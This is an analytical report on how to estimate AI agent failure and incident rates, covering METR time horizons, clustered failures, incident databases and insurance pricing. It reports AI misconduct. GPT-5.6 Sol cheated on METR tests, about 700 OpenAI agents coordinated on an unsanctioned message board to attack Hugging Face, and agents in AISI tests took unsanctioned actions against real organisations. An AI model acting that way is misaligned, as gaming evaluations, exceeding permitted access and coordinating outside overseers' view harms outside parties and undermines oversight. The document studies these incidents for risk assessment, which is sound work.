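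Khanal and colleagues show that the time a person needs for a task is an uneven measure of an agent's exposure to failure. On a score that gives credit for partly finished work, agents fell from 0.90 on the shortest programming tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes need four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for programming tasks of similar length. A single half-life measured in human minutes would therefore be misleading for an agent that does both.

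The most direct measurement of a hazard comes from *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026). Serval gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. At every step, the model had to keep count of the records, copy and add up the details of the current one, and recognise any record it had seen before. Serval scored these three tasks separately at each step, and for each task included only runs in which the model had not yet made that kind of error.

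The model never lost count in 8,000 steps over 20 runs. Its hazard of making an error in processing the current record stayed at about 0.4% per step, although Serval's data could not rule out a moderate rise. The hazard of making an error in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, and a repeat on another machine gave almost the same result. The model would have about a 69% chance of completing 200 steps without a duplicate-recognition error at the earlier rate, and a 10% chance at the later rate.

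Even this rise does not show that the model was deteriorating, because the work also became harder, as it often does in a long project. Some duplicates repeated a record from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and those could only appear late in the ledger. When the gap was 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 duplicates in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It also mistook 39 new records for old ones in the second half, compared with one in the first, perhaps because there were more old records to confuse them with.

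Serval also found that the surrounding text matters more than the step number. Inserting irrelevant text before every record made the model lose count in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval added ten to the count in one of the model's earlier answers, and the model carried the error forward every time until it was reminded of the true figure. Scoring each line separately would count that single mistake dozens of times.

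These experiments give some reason to doubt that the hazard is constant over long chains of dependent steps, particularly for smaller models that answer without reasoning first. They provide little evidence about the strongest agents now in use, which were not among the models tested step by step and can often check their own work.

### The same runs scored in different ways

The definition of failure can matter more than the shape of the curve. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts a run as a failure if the agent breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Counting those runs as failures gave a 50% time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting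 them as successes gave one of over 270 hours.

METR also tried leaving those runs out. According to R&D World, this gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because it removed the data for several of the longest tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, but the exponential, Weibull and log-logistic curves give nearly the same 50% horizon because the data are most informative there. People first had to decide whether an agent that reaches the right answer by cheating has succeeded, so better curve-fitting would not have resolved the disagreement.

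The answer depends on what the horizon is for. The higher figure may be useful to someone who wants to know what the model can do. A company that wants to delegate work needs the lower one, and should probably also count cheating separately, since an unauthorised action may do more harm than an unfinished task.

### From failed tasks to incidents

A failed task is usually harmless. For example, code fails its tests and someone tries again. An incident can occur whether or not the task succeeds, so a higher success rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents.

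Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its tasks, one failure in 500 destroys a customer's data, and one success in 250 involves an unauthorised shortcut that causes harm. Per thousand tasks, failures cause one incident and successes cause two, for a total of three. A new version succeeds on 80% of tasks, with the same risk per failure and per success. Its failures cause 0.4 incidents per thousand tasks and its successes cause 3.2, for a total of 3.6. The new version fails 60% less often but causes 20% more incidents.

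METR's tasks also differ from ordinary work in being self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the result as a whole. Customers may avoid tasks that an agent often fails, or check its work before using it, which lowers the incident rate. As the agent's time horizon grows, they may also give it longer tasks and broader permissions, which can raise the rate.

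A time horizon still helps an operator estimate how often work will need to be redone and decide where to place human checks. Repeated runs also show whether a failure is likely to recur on the same task.

Even a perfect record on these tests would prove little about rare incidents. Running each of METR's 228 tasks six times gives 1,368 runs. If the runs were independent and none contained a serious incident, the calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about one in 450 runs. If runs of the same task always had the same outcome, there would be only 228 independent results, and the limit would be about one in 76. An operator with millions of runs in service can learn far more, but only if someone checks the successful runs for incidents as well as the failed ones.

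## Agents that fail together: the incidents of July 2026

Repeated runs of one task can all fail because the task is too hard, even if the agents have no contact. Agents in contact can also lead one another into the same failure. In July 2026, two tests of agents' hacking skills produced failures that were clearly not independent, and the number of failures in each test depends on what an assessor counts as a single failure.

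### One failure or 700?

On 8 July OpenAI began a test that launched tens of thousands of agents. OpenAI intends its agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and evaluation settings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents in the test communicated on an unsanctioned message board, which a single agent had started. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, both AI-safety groups. OpenAI gave no number of agents in its own report but called METR's figure accurate, according to *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

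The 700 agents that attacked the same company in the same few days clearly did not choose to do so independently, so their attacks don't count as 700 independent failures. The standard error of a Poisson count is its square root, so 700 independent failures would determine the failure rate to within 1/√700, or about 4%. One failure leaves the rate almost unknown, since the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 0.025 to 5.6, a 220-fold range.

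Suppose an assessor expects one attack in every 50 tests of this size and starts with a gamma(1; 50 tests) prior. She then watches ten tests, one of which produces an attack like this one.

| What she enters | Posterior | Expected number in the next test | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack | gamma(2; 60) | 0.033 | 97% |
| Two attacks | gamma(3; 60) | 0.050 | 95% |
| 700 attacks | gamma(701; 60) | 11.7 | 0.001% |

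The last forecast is absurd, since nine of her ten tests had no attack at all.

Counting attacks still requires some judgement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board, and that staff decided the test did not need to stop. Agents also got into other outside services, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. An assessor could treat this as one long event or as several. Her choice matters far more than the exact number of agents, because a 701st agent would change nothing of importance, while a second attack raises her expected number of attacks by half.

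The exposure is just as easy to get wrong. Of the message board's 1,200 users, 700 (58%) joined the attack. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, those 700 were 2.3% of them. Neither figure is the chance that an agent working alone would attack anyone.

An assessor forecasting how often attacks start should count attacks, but someone planning the clean-up also needs the number of agents involved. A log should therefore record both.

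### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a smaller cluster in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

If the actions were independent and equally likely in every run, each run would average 19/122, or 0.156. The chance of none in a run would be exp(−0.156), or 85.6%, so the expected number of affected runs would be

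122 × (1 − exp(−19/122)) ≈ 17.6

The actual number was ten. The chance of 19 independent actions landing in ten runs or fewer is about one in 18 million.

Some of this clustering comes from differences between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions. The table gives a separate rate for each model.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Affected runs | Expected affected runs if independent |
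|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using separate rates lowers the expected total only from 17.6 to 16. Even among the Mythos 5 runs alone, the chance that 17 independent actions would fall in nine or fewer runs is about one in 3,000.

AISI says that the 19 actions were "not separate incidents". Most came from one agent's sustained activity, and later agents used what an earlier one had left behind, so even the ten affected runs may not be ten independent failures. The quasi-Poisson correction would treat the 19 actions as between four and ten independent ones, depending on how they divide among the nine Mythos 5 runs. But to forecast the next cluster, an assessor needs a model of how failures come to occur together.

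### Shocks that hit several agents

Two agents can fail together because something they share goes wrong, such as a tool they both call. The Marshall-Olkin model, named after the statisticians who introduced it in 1967, gives each agent its own constant failure rate, λ₁ or λ₂. It then adds shocks that make both fail at once, at a constant rate λ₁₂. The chance that one agent survives past s and the other past t is

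P(T₁ > s, T₂ > t) = exp(−λ₁s − λ₂t − λ₁₂ max(s, t))

Suppose each agent fails by itself eight times per thousand hours, and shocks arrive twice per thousand hours. Each agent then fails at a total rate of 0.01 per hour, and its record looks exponential when examined alone. But the chance that both fail at least once in the next ten hours is 2.6%, compared with 0.9% for independent agents with the same total rates.

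A joint failure raises the estimated shock rate, while a solo failure raises the estimated solo rate. Suppose the assessor has a gamma(8; 1,000 agent-hours) prior for solo failures and a gamma(1; 500 hours) prior for shocks. The two agents run for ten hours, restarting at once after any failure, and their only failure is a joint one. Her estimate of the shock rate rises from 2.0 to 3.9 per thousand hours, and her estimate of each agent's solo rate falls from 8.0 to 7.8.

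In this model, a shock makes every agent in the group fail at the same instant. In the attack on Hugging Face, however, agents joined at different times, and about 500 of the message-board users never joined. A looser version of the model gives each agent some probability of failing when a shock arrives, but a single attack provides little evidence of how much that probability varies between shocks.

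### Failures that arrive in batches

A compound Poisson process ignores which agents fail and describes only how often clusters occur and how large they are. Clusters arrive at a constant rate ν, and each has a random size X. If M clusters arrive in exposure t, the total number of failures is

N = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_M

This total has mean νt × E[X] and variance νt × E[X²], where E means the average. If every cluster has size one, the variance equals the mean and the process is an ordinary Poisson process.

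Suppose failure clusters occur at an average rate of one per 100,000 task-hours. If 90% of clusters involve one agent and 10% involve 91, the average size is ten. The chance of no failures in 50,000 task-hours is exp(−0.5), or 61%. For a Poisson process with the same average number of failures, it is exp(−5), or 0.7%. In the clustered case, the variance of the number of failures is about 83 times the mean.

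After each new cluster, the assessor adds one to her count of clusters, whatever the cluster's size, and updates ν with Ben's two additions. She uses the size to update her beliefs about cluster sizes. A cluster of 91 therefore raises her estimate of how often clusters start by the same amount as a cluster of one, but it makes her expect larger clusters.

Cluster sizes are hard to estimate if a few large clusters account for most of the failures. In this example, there is a 12% chance that none of the first 20 clusters is large. In that case, an assessor who relied on those 20 would estimate the average size as one, a tenth of the true figure.

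### A failure probability that a batch shares

Agents can also fail together without any shock if they are all attempting something that suits them badly. The beta-binomial model gives every agent in a batch the same failure probability p, which varies from batch to batch. The values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with parameters a and b and mean a/(a + b). The chance that k of n agents fail is

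P(k fail) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents from n, and B is the beta function, which normalizes the beta curve as Γ normalizes the gamma curve.

With a = 1 and b = 9, the average failure probability is 10%. A batch of ten agents has a 47% chance of no failures, compared with 35% if the agents were independent. The chance that all ten fail is about one in 92,000, compared with one in ten billion.

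If the first agent fails, the chance that the next one in the batch fails rises from 1/10 to 2/11, or 18%. If the first agent succeeds, that chance falls to 1/11, or 9%. METR's repeated runs of one task showed the same pattern, where an early failure meant that later attempts were more likely to fail. The assessor would also have to be uncertain about a and b to learn anything about the next batch from this one.

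The correlation between two agents in a batch is ρ = 1/(a + b + 1), or 1/11 in the example. For estimating the average failure probability across batches, n agents are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At that correlation, 1,200 agents in one batch are worth about 11, and a million would also be worth about 11. As in the correlated tests of safety systems, making the same test longer soon stops helping. The assessor needs more batches.

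### Failures that trigger others

In a Hawkes process, each failure temporarily raises the rate of further failures:

λ(t) = μ + Σ αβ exp(−β(t − tᵢ)), summed over all failures before t

The constant μ is the rate of fresh failures. The branching ratio α is the average number of further failures that each failure directly triggers, and β sets how quickly the effect fades. These further failures can trigger others, so a fresh failure starts a cluster with an average size of 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if α is 0.5 and 10 if α is 0.9. If α is above 1, a cluster can keep growing until something outside the model stops it, such as the end of the test.

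Suppose μ is 0.01 per hour, α is 0.5 and β is 1 per hour. At a quiet time, the chance of no failure in the next hour is 99%. Immediately after a failure it is 72%, and ten hours later it is 99% again. Unlike Anna, an assessor who has fixed all three numbers still changes her forecast after a failure, but only for a few hours. A year of frequent failures would not change what she expects at the next quiet time.

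If she doesn't know μ and α, she has to divide each failure between the two estimates according to the chance that it is fresh, which is μ/λ(t). A failure six minutes after an isolated one has a 2% chance of being fresh, so it mostly raises her estimate of α. A failure ten hours after has a 99.8% chance, so it raises her estimate of μ. When she knows which failures are fresh, each estimate again takes two additions. For μ, she adds the number of fresh failures and the number of hours. For α, she adds the number of triggered failures and the number of failures that have had time to trigger others.

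One large cluster is weak evidence about α. If each failure triggers a Poisson number of others with mean α, the chance that a cluster reaches 700 is about one in 13,000 when α is 0.9 and about 3% when α is 1. This suggests that α was near or above 1 during the attack on Hugging Face, but the model may be wrong. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent coordinating the work of hundreds of others, which is quite different from each agent drawing in one more.

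### Errors passing through a car's perception system

Triggering is easier to study inside a self-driving car, where errors follow a known route from one stage of the software to the next. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, modelled two detectors, one for flat camera images and one for three-dimensional laser scans, that feed a module for locating objects. (This is Fenglian Pan. Rong Pan led the reanalysis of California's disengagement records.)

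The locating module makes primary errors by itself at a constant rate λ⁰. Each error in a detector then adds a contribution that fades with time:

λ(t) = λ⁰ + Σ α exp(−β(t − tⱼ)), summed over earlier detector errors

In this version, each detector error causes α/β locating errors on average. For their numerical test, Fenglian Pan and her co-authors replaced α with αβ, as in the Hawkes formula above, which makes the average α. With α and β both at 0.3, the average is 1 in the first version and 0.3 in the second, so anyone comparing fitted values has to check which formula each value came from. Errors pass only downstream in both versions, so they cannot feed back and multiply as they can in a Hawkes process.

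The numerical test used two detectors that each made 0.2 errors per unit of time and a locating module with a primary rate of 0.5. At α = 0.3, the detectors add 0.12 locating errors per unit of time, about a fifth of the total. Over 5,000 units of time, the standard fitting method gave average estimates close to the true values: 0.48 for the primary rate and just under 0.30 for α.

To save computing time, the team also divided the record into windows and ignored triggering between windows. With 100 windows, the estimates remained close to the true values. With 500, the estimated primary rate rose to 0.53 and α fell to 0.25, because more of the triggered errors were separated from their causes in earlier windows and so looked like primary errors. An assessor who splits an agent log by day or by session can make the same mistake.

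The main experiment used a physics-based driving simulator. The team injected errors into the two detectors to imitate clear weather, snow, rain and fog, at rates of up to 60% in fog. In four scenarios the weather lasted for the whole 200 seconds, and in three it came and went. They repeated each scenario 30 times, fitted the models to the first 180 seconds, and forecast the number of errors in the last 20 seconds.

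In steady weather, the propagation model forecast about as well as the Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz curves and a constant-rate Poisson process. When the weather came and went, its forecasts were significantly more accurate than theirs. A constant rate was therefore good enough in steady weather, even though many of the errors were not independent.

The advantage in changing weather may come partly from the timing of the injected errors. Fenglian Pan and colleagues injected errors during 80 of the first 180 seconds but throughout the last 20, so a constant rate learned from the first 180 would miss more than half of the errors' effect in the last 20. A model that switched between one rate for good weather and another for bad might also have done well, but the team did not include one in the comparison. They also assumed that the primary rate is constant because car makers have to meet strict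 safety standards, but those standards are a reason to expect a low rate, not necessarily a constant one. They say the next step is to use data from real driving.

### Why counts cannot separate triggering from differences

The simulator's team knew that errors were passing between stages because they had injected the errors themselves. An assessor who has only AISI's counts cannot tell whether some runs were riskier from the start or each action led to others.

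Both explanations fit the Mythos 5 runs. If action rates differ between runs and follow a gamma distribution with mean 0.395 and shape parameter a = 0.24, the model predicts a total of 17 actions, spread over nine of the 43 runs. If the runs are alike but actions can trigger further actions, the model predicts the same totals with 0.235 untriggered actions per run on average and a branching ratio of 0.41.

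More runs would not necessarily show whether incidents occur in clusters or their rate varies between runs. If the incidents follow a Poisson process whose rate varies between runs according to a gamma distribution, the counts have a negative binomial distribution. A compound Poisson process with identical runs and a suitable distribution of cluster sizes produces the same negative binomial distribution.

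Even the times of the failures may not distinguish a constant unknown rate from one that rises with each failure. After k failures in t hours, Ben's estimated rate is (a + k)/(b + t). If a fleet's actual rate followed that formula, each failure would make the next more likely, but the fleet would produce every possible record with exactly the same probability as Ben's model of a constant unknown rate.

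The best way to prevent another cluster depends on which explanation is right. If earlier actions triggered later ones, blocking that influence would have reduced the 17 actions to about ten. If some runs were simply riskier than others, blocking influence between actions would have prevented none, and AISI would do better to find out what made those runs risky.

| Record | If failures trigger others | If runs only differ |
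|---|---|---|
| Exact times | Failures usually bunch up soon after an earlier one | Failures are spread through the riskier runs |
| Model, version, task and instructions | Clusters remain among identical runs | Clusters disappear once the log covers the differences that matter |
| Messages and shared files | Failures become more likely after contact | Contact makes no difference |
| Runs isolated at random | Fewer failures than in connected runs | As many failures as in connected runs |

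The random comparison is the most convincing, because a temporary fault in a shared tool can also cause a burst of failures, and agents may seek contact because they are already in trouble. It detects triggering between runs, but to test for triggering within a run, someone would have to restart copies from just before the first unsanctioned action, block that action in half of them, and compare what follows.

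Each July record contains signs of both explanations. AISI found that faulty instructions in a number of runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, but agents also misbehaved in some runs with adequate instructions. In OpenAI's test, the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and they then found one another. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had used the message board, so their data cannot show how the thousands of others behaved without it.

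Transcripts of the worst cases are not enough to estimate how failures spread in ordinary use. In their reliability paper, Pan and colleagues ask for deployment records that show what each agent passed to which other agents, where each piece of information came from, who checked it independently, and how much work the agents did in total. They know of no long-running field log that contains all this.

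### A constant rate for clusters

An assessor can still use the exponential model if she applies it to clusters of failures. In both the compound Poisson and the Hawkes process, clusters start independently at a constant rate, although the failures within them are far from independent. If she doesn't know that rate, she can update her estimate of it with Ben's two additions, without estimating a branching ratio or deciding why the agents failed together. A company that would shut down its whole fleet after any attack also cares most about the number of attacks.

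She should choose a rule for grouping failures into clusters before she looks at the data. If she groups failures that occur within a day of one another, a week-long attack with a two-day pause will count as two clusters. Grouping failures by contact between agents would avoid that, but it requires better logs.

The main problem is that clusters are rare. By the formula Kalra and Paddock used for road deaths, estimating the rate of clusters to within 20% requires observing 96 of them, and waiting for 96 attacks would be unacceptable. The two July clusters may not even count as independent observations, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both tests. The number of tests without a cluster is also uncertain. AISI is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed, and a test adds to the exposure only if someone would have noticed a failure. AISI is also tightening internet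 access and adding live monitoring, so the old rate may not apply to its next test.

These rates are even harder to apply to ordinary use. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse, and it says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype the company never intended to release.

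If an assessor discounted AISI's ten affected runs in 122, as she might after a software update, her estimate would still be 8%. She needs a separate factor for how much safer or riskier ordinary use is than testing, and the July records contain almost no information about its size. If ordinary runs were a thousand times safer, a million of them would still include about 82 with unsanctioned actions. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, so either the true rate is lower than that or most cases have gone unnoticed.

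## Public counts of AI incidents without usage figures

AISI knew how many test runs it had audited, but outsiders rarely know how often people use a deployed AI system. They learn about its failures mostly from news stories. Two public collections gather these stories.

The AI Incident Database records harms and near harms from AI systems, and anyone can submit a report. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that the database had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and that 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them. Human editors had turned the submissions into 1,460 incidents. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is largely automated. It takes clusters of news stories from a commercial news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards that could have led to harm, and unrelated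 events. By November 2026 the OECD listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards.

The AI Incident Database and OECD counts have both been rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026. Figures for past years also change as late reports come in, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

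The number of entries in an incident database can differ from the number of incidents. The OECD's monitor processes stories in four-day windows, so a lawsuit months after an event can create a second entry. Mengesha's team searched the monitor for cases in which US chatbots had contributed to self-harm, and found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. In the AI Incident Database, some entries described whole populations of users, so 12 entries on the same subject represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations.

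### Three unknowns in one count

Even a perfect list of reported incidents would not give a failure rate. If λ is the number of incidents per use, E is the number of uses, and p is the chance that an incident enters the database, then

expected reports = λ × E × p

Doubling any one of these doubles the expected count.

| Change | Incidents per million uses | Million uses | Chance of being reported | Expected reports |
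|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 500 | 10% | 100 |
| Failure rate doubles | 4 | 500 | 10% | 200 |
| Use doubles | 2 | 1,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Reporting doubles | 2 | 500 | 20% | 200 |
| Rate falls by three-quarters, use grows eightfold | 0.5 | 4,000 | 10% | 200 |

In the last row, the system has become four times safer per use while the count has doubled.

The reporting chance p can change a lot without anyone noticing. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps between a harm and a database entry. Someone has to detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and then the database's staff have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. If 70% of incidents pass each step, about 12% reach the database. Raising the pass rate to 80% at every step brings that to 26%, which more than doubles the count. A chatbot's shocking answer to an English-speaking customer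 is much more likely to reach the database than a credit-scoring model's unnoticed penalty on certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press.

Companies miss incidents too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

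### What more reports can teach

If an assessor knew E and p, she could update λ with Ben's two additions, using p × E as the exposure. If she doesn't know E and p, the count alone can't isolate λ, because its Poisson probability depends only on the product μ = λEp. A safe system with heavy use and a dangerous one with light use can have the same μ. Any given count is then as probable in one case as in the other, so by Bayes' rule, observing it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two cases.

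Suppose her 95% range for λ extends a factor of 10 either side of her best guess. For exposure the factor is 2, and for reporting it is 5. If the three uncertainties are independent and bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, their squared widths add. They are (ln 10)² = 5.30, (ln 2)² = 0.48 and (ln 5)² = 2.59. Once she knows the product exactly, the squared width that remains for λ is

5.30 × (0.48 + 2.59) / (5.30 + 0.48 + 2.59) = 1.94

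Its square root is 1.39, and exp(1.39) is about 4, so her range for λ still runs from about a quarter of her new best guess to about four times it.

| Reports observed | 95% range for the product, either way | 95% range for the failure rate, either way |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Factor of 1.8 | Factor of 4.2 |
| 100 | Factor of 1.2 | Factor of 4.1 |
| 10,000 | Factor of 1.02 | Factor of 4.0 |

Nearly everything she can learn about λ from the reports comes from the first ten. After that, other evidence would help her more. With a large count, knowing the exact usage would narrow her range for λ to a factor of 3.7, and knowing the exact reporting chance would narrow it to a factor of 1.9. Exact usage figures help less here only because she was already fairly sure of the usage.

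If usage and reporting stay the same, she can still forecast next year's number of reports, because that requires only the product. Comparing failure rates between two years also requires usage and reporting to stay the same. The rise from 233 to 362 reports is too large to be chance if the reports are independent, since the 95% interval for the increase runs from about 32% to 83%. But if usage tripled over the year and the reporting chance stayed the same, the failure rate fell by 48%. If usage tripled and the reporting chance halved, the failure rate rose by 4%.

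### Phases borrowed from epidemics

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they count infections, because the number of reported cases depends on how many people get tested. Abraham and colleagues therefore adapt the phases that health agencies use in an epidemic. A type of AI incident can go from no recorded cases to rare cases and then to rapid growth. It may then settle at a high level, come partly under control, and become rare again. They suggest policies for each phase, from early monitoring to audits and mandatory reporting.

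They correct the counts for late reports, divide by a measure of exposure, and adjust for media attention before looking for changes in the rate.

For self-driving cars, Abraham and colleagues could check the AI Incident Database against the collision reports that California requires. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database had at most four incidents in any month, while the state's records had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12. When the researchers assigned phases from each series separately, the results agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Phases assigned from the database therefore deserve little trust for AI systems that have no independent records to check them against.

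Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while incidents per million miles declined. Abraham and colleagues infer that more driving, rather than more dangerous cars, explains the number of incidents. That is plausible, but a trend at least this strong would appear about 27% of the time even if the rate per mile were constant.

They argue that experts can do better than the models, and try to do so by reading the incident reports for signs that Waymo and Cruise had expanded. But they assume that developers rarely make their cars less safe, so that new incidents mostly reflect more driving. They have therefore settled the value of λ before looking at the data. The assumption can fail, as it did when a software update introduced Waymo's school-bus fault.

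There are no usage figures for deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that users had given eight software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found a lasting rise in risk from March 2022. The later period met the criteria for "mitigated" under their six-phase rules, but the researchers labelled it "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk at a structural level. Their caution is reasonable, but the label reflects their judgement rather than the counts.

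### Classifying trends, and declining to

Mengesha and colleagues try to establish only whether exposure and harm per exposure rose or fell between two periods. The analyst first writes a narrow question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count, and over what period. She then estimates total harm and exposure in each period, using direct measurements if possible, partial sources if not, and experts as a last resort.

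A trend is "escalating" if both exposure and harm per exposure are rising. It is "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, though total harm can still increase. When exposure is falling, the trend is "concentrating" if harm per exposure is rising and "receding" if it is falling too.

In Mengesha and colleagues' main case study, the exposure is conversations in which US users seek support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harm is a response that encourages these thoughts or fails to discourage them. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and had tested how often its models responded badly. The researchers combined these figures with estimates of the number of users.

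| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

They classify the trend as "mitigating" with a probability of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" with 31.6% and "escalating" with 9.8%. They allow for wide uncertainty, so the 95% interval for the change in the share runs from a fall of 82% to a rise of 73%.

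The result mostly reflects the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests rather than incident reports. Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm by multiplying the number of conversations by this share, so dividing harm by exposure mostly recovers it. The tests used conversations chosen to be challenging, and the team applies the share to other companies' chatbots as well. An error in the share would carry through to the result, while an error in the number of users would largely cancel out. The AI Incident Database had only two matching entries for 2024, and the team's rule for its automated search is to draw no conclusion from fewer than three in either period.

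They also abstain if the plausible range for a quantity spans more than a factor of 100, if experts cannot agree, or if the trends are too uncertain to compare. They abstained on cyberattacks that use AI against large financial firms. In data from the telecoms company Verizon, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. They thought the fall was probably noise, and nobody had counted the attacks that failed. They also abstained on wrongful arrests from facial recognition, because few cases were documented and the latest survey of how many US cities used the technology dated from 2020.

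Declining to estimate an incident rate is a useful result because it shows which figure is missing. A Bayesian analyst should expect this result when the data determine only the product of the rate and the amount of usage.

### An insurance index of incidents per use

Insurers would like an AI equivalent of deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build one for the most capable general-purpose systems. Their incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as content reports and banned accounts. Their usage index combines user numbers for ChatGPT and Gemini, daily messages, the amount of text that models process, and business spending, which they count twice.

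From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by over 80%. To test this, Trout and colleagues recalculated the indices, leaving out one series at a time.

| | 2025 value, if 2023 = 1 | Range with one series left out |
|---|---|---|
| Incident index | 3.8 | 2.5 to 5.9 |
| Usage index | 19.3 | 15.1 to 33.6 |
| Incidents relative to usage | 0.20 | 0.11 to 0.31 |

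The ratio fell in 35 of the 36 versions that left out two series. It rose sharply in the version that dropped the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, leaving only company disclosures. The paper attributes this rise partly to missing 2023 data.

These ranges show how much the answer depends on the choice of series, but they are not confidence intervals for the failure rate. Leaving out one series does not remove a bias that several share. If the chance that an incident is reported fell to a fifth of its 2023 level, the failure rate per use would not have improved. Trout and colleagues suspect that growing under-reporting affects the AI Incident Database more than extra media attention does. Company disclosures have a different problem, because a company that looks harder for misuse will find more of it. They also include harms that the company prevented, which would make the true improvement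 larger than the index suggests.

Usage is no easier to measure. Newer models generate long stretches of reasoning before they answer, so the amount of text can grow much faster than the number of tasks. Spending can rise simply because customers choose a more expensive model. The choice of unit greatly affects the result. AI Incident Database entries per dollar of business spending fell by 91% over two years. In the only comparison within one company, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports per ChatGPT message fell by 12.5% over one year.

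The index is an analysis by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where the lead author works, and his co-authors include employees of QBE, Generali and Aon. These firms could profit from a market for AI insurance, and a falling incident rate makes AI look easier to insure. This justifies checking the index carefully, but not dismissing it. The paper lists most of the weaknesses above and warns that the worst incidents may be getting worse, which a ratio of counts cannot show.

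### How insurers price a client with few claims

Unlike a reader of incident databases, an insurer has clients with a reason to report their losses, and it can ask them how much they use AI. The difficulty is that a single client may have only one claim, or none.

Actuaries handle this with credibility weighting. They estimate a client's claim rate as a weighted average of its own record and the average for similar clients:

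estimate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × group rate, where Z = t / (t + K)

Here t is the client's exposure, and K is the group's average rate divided by the variance of its clients' true rates. As with Waymo's crash rates in different cities, a client's own record counts for less when the clients' true rates are similar.

Suppose companies using AI agents average 4 claims per million tasks, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 2 per million. K is then 4/2², or 1 million tasks. A client with no claims in 500,000 tasks gets a weight Z of 0.5/1.5, or a third. Its estimated rate is two-thirds of 4, or 2.7 per million, so the insurer gives it a discount without treating it as risk-free. If it had one claim, the estimate would be 3.3 per million.

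In the gamma-Poisson model, this weighted average equals Ben's posterior mean, and K equals b. Here the matching prior has a = 4 and b = 1 million tasks. With other distributions, credibility weighting generally gives only the best straight-line approximation to the Bayesian estimate. It also gives just the mean, so an insurer that wants the probability of five claims next year still needs the whole posterior.

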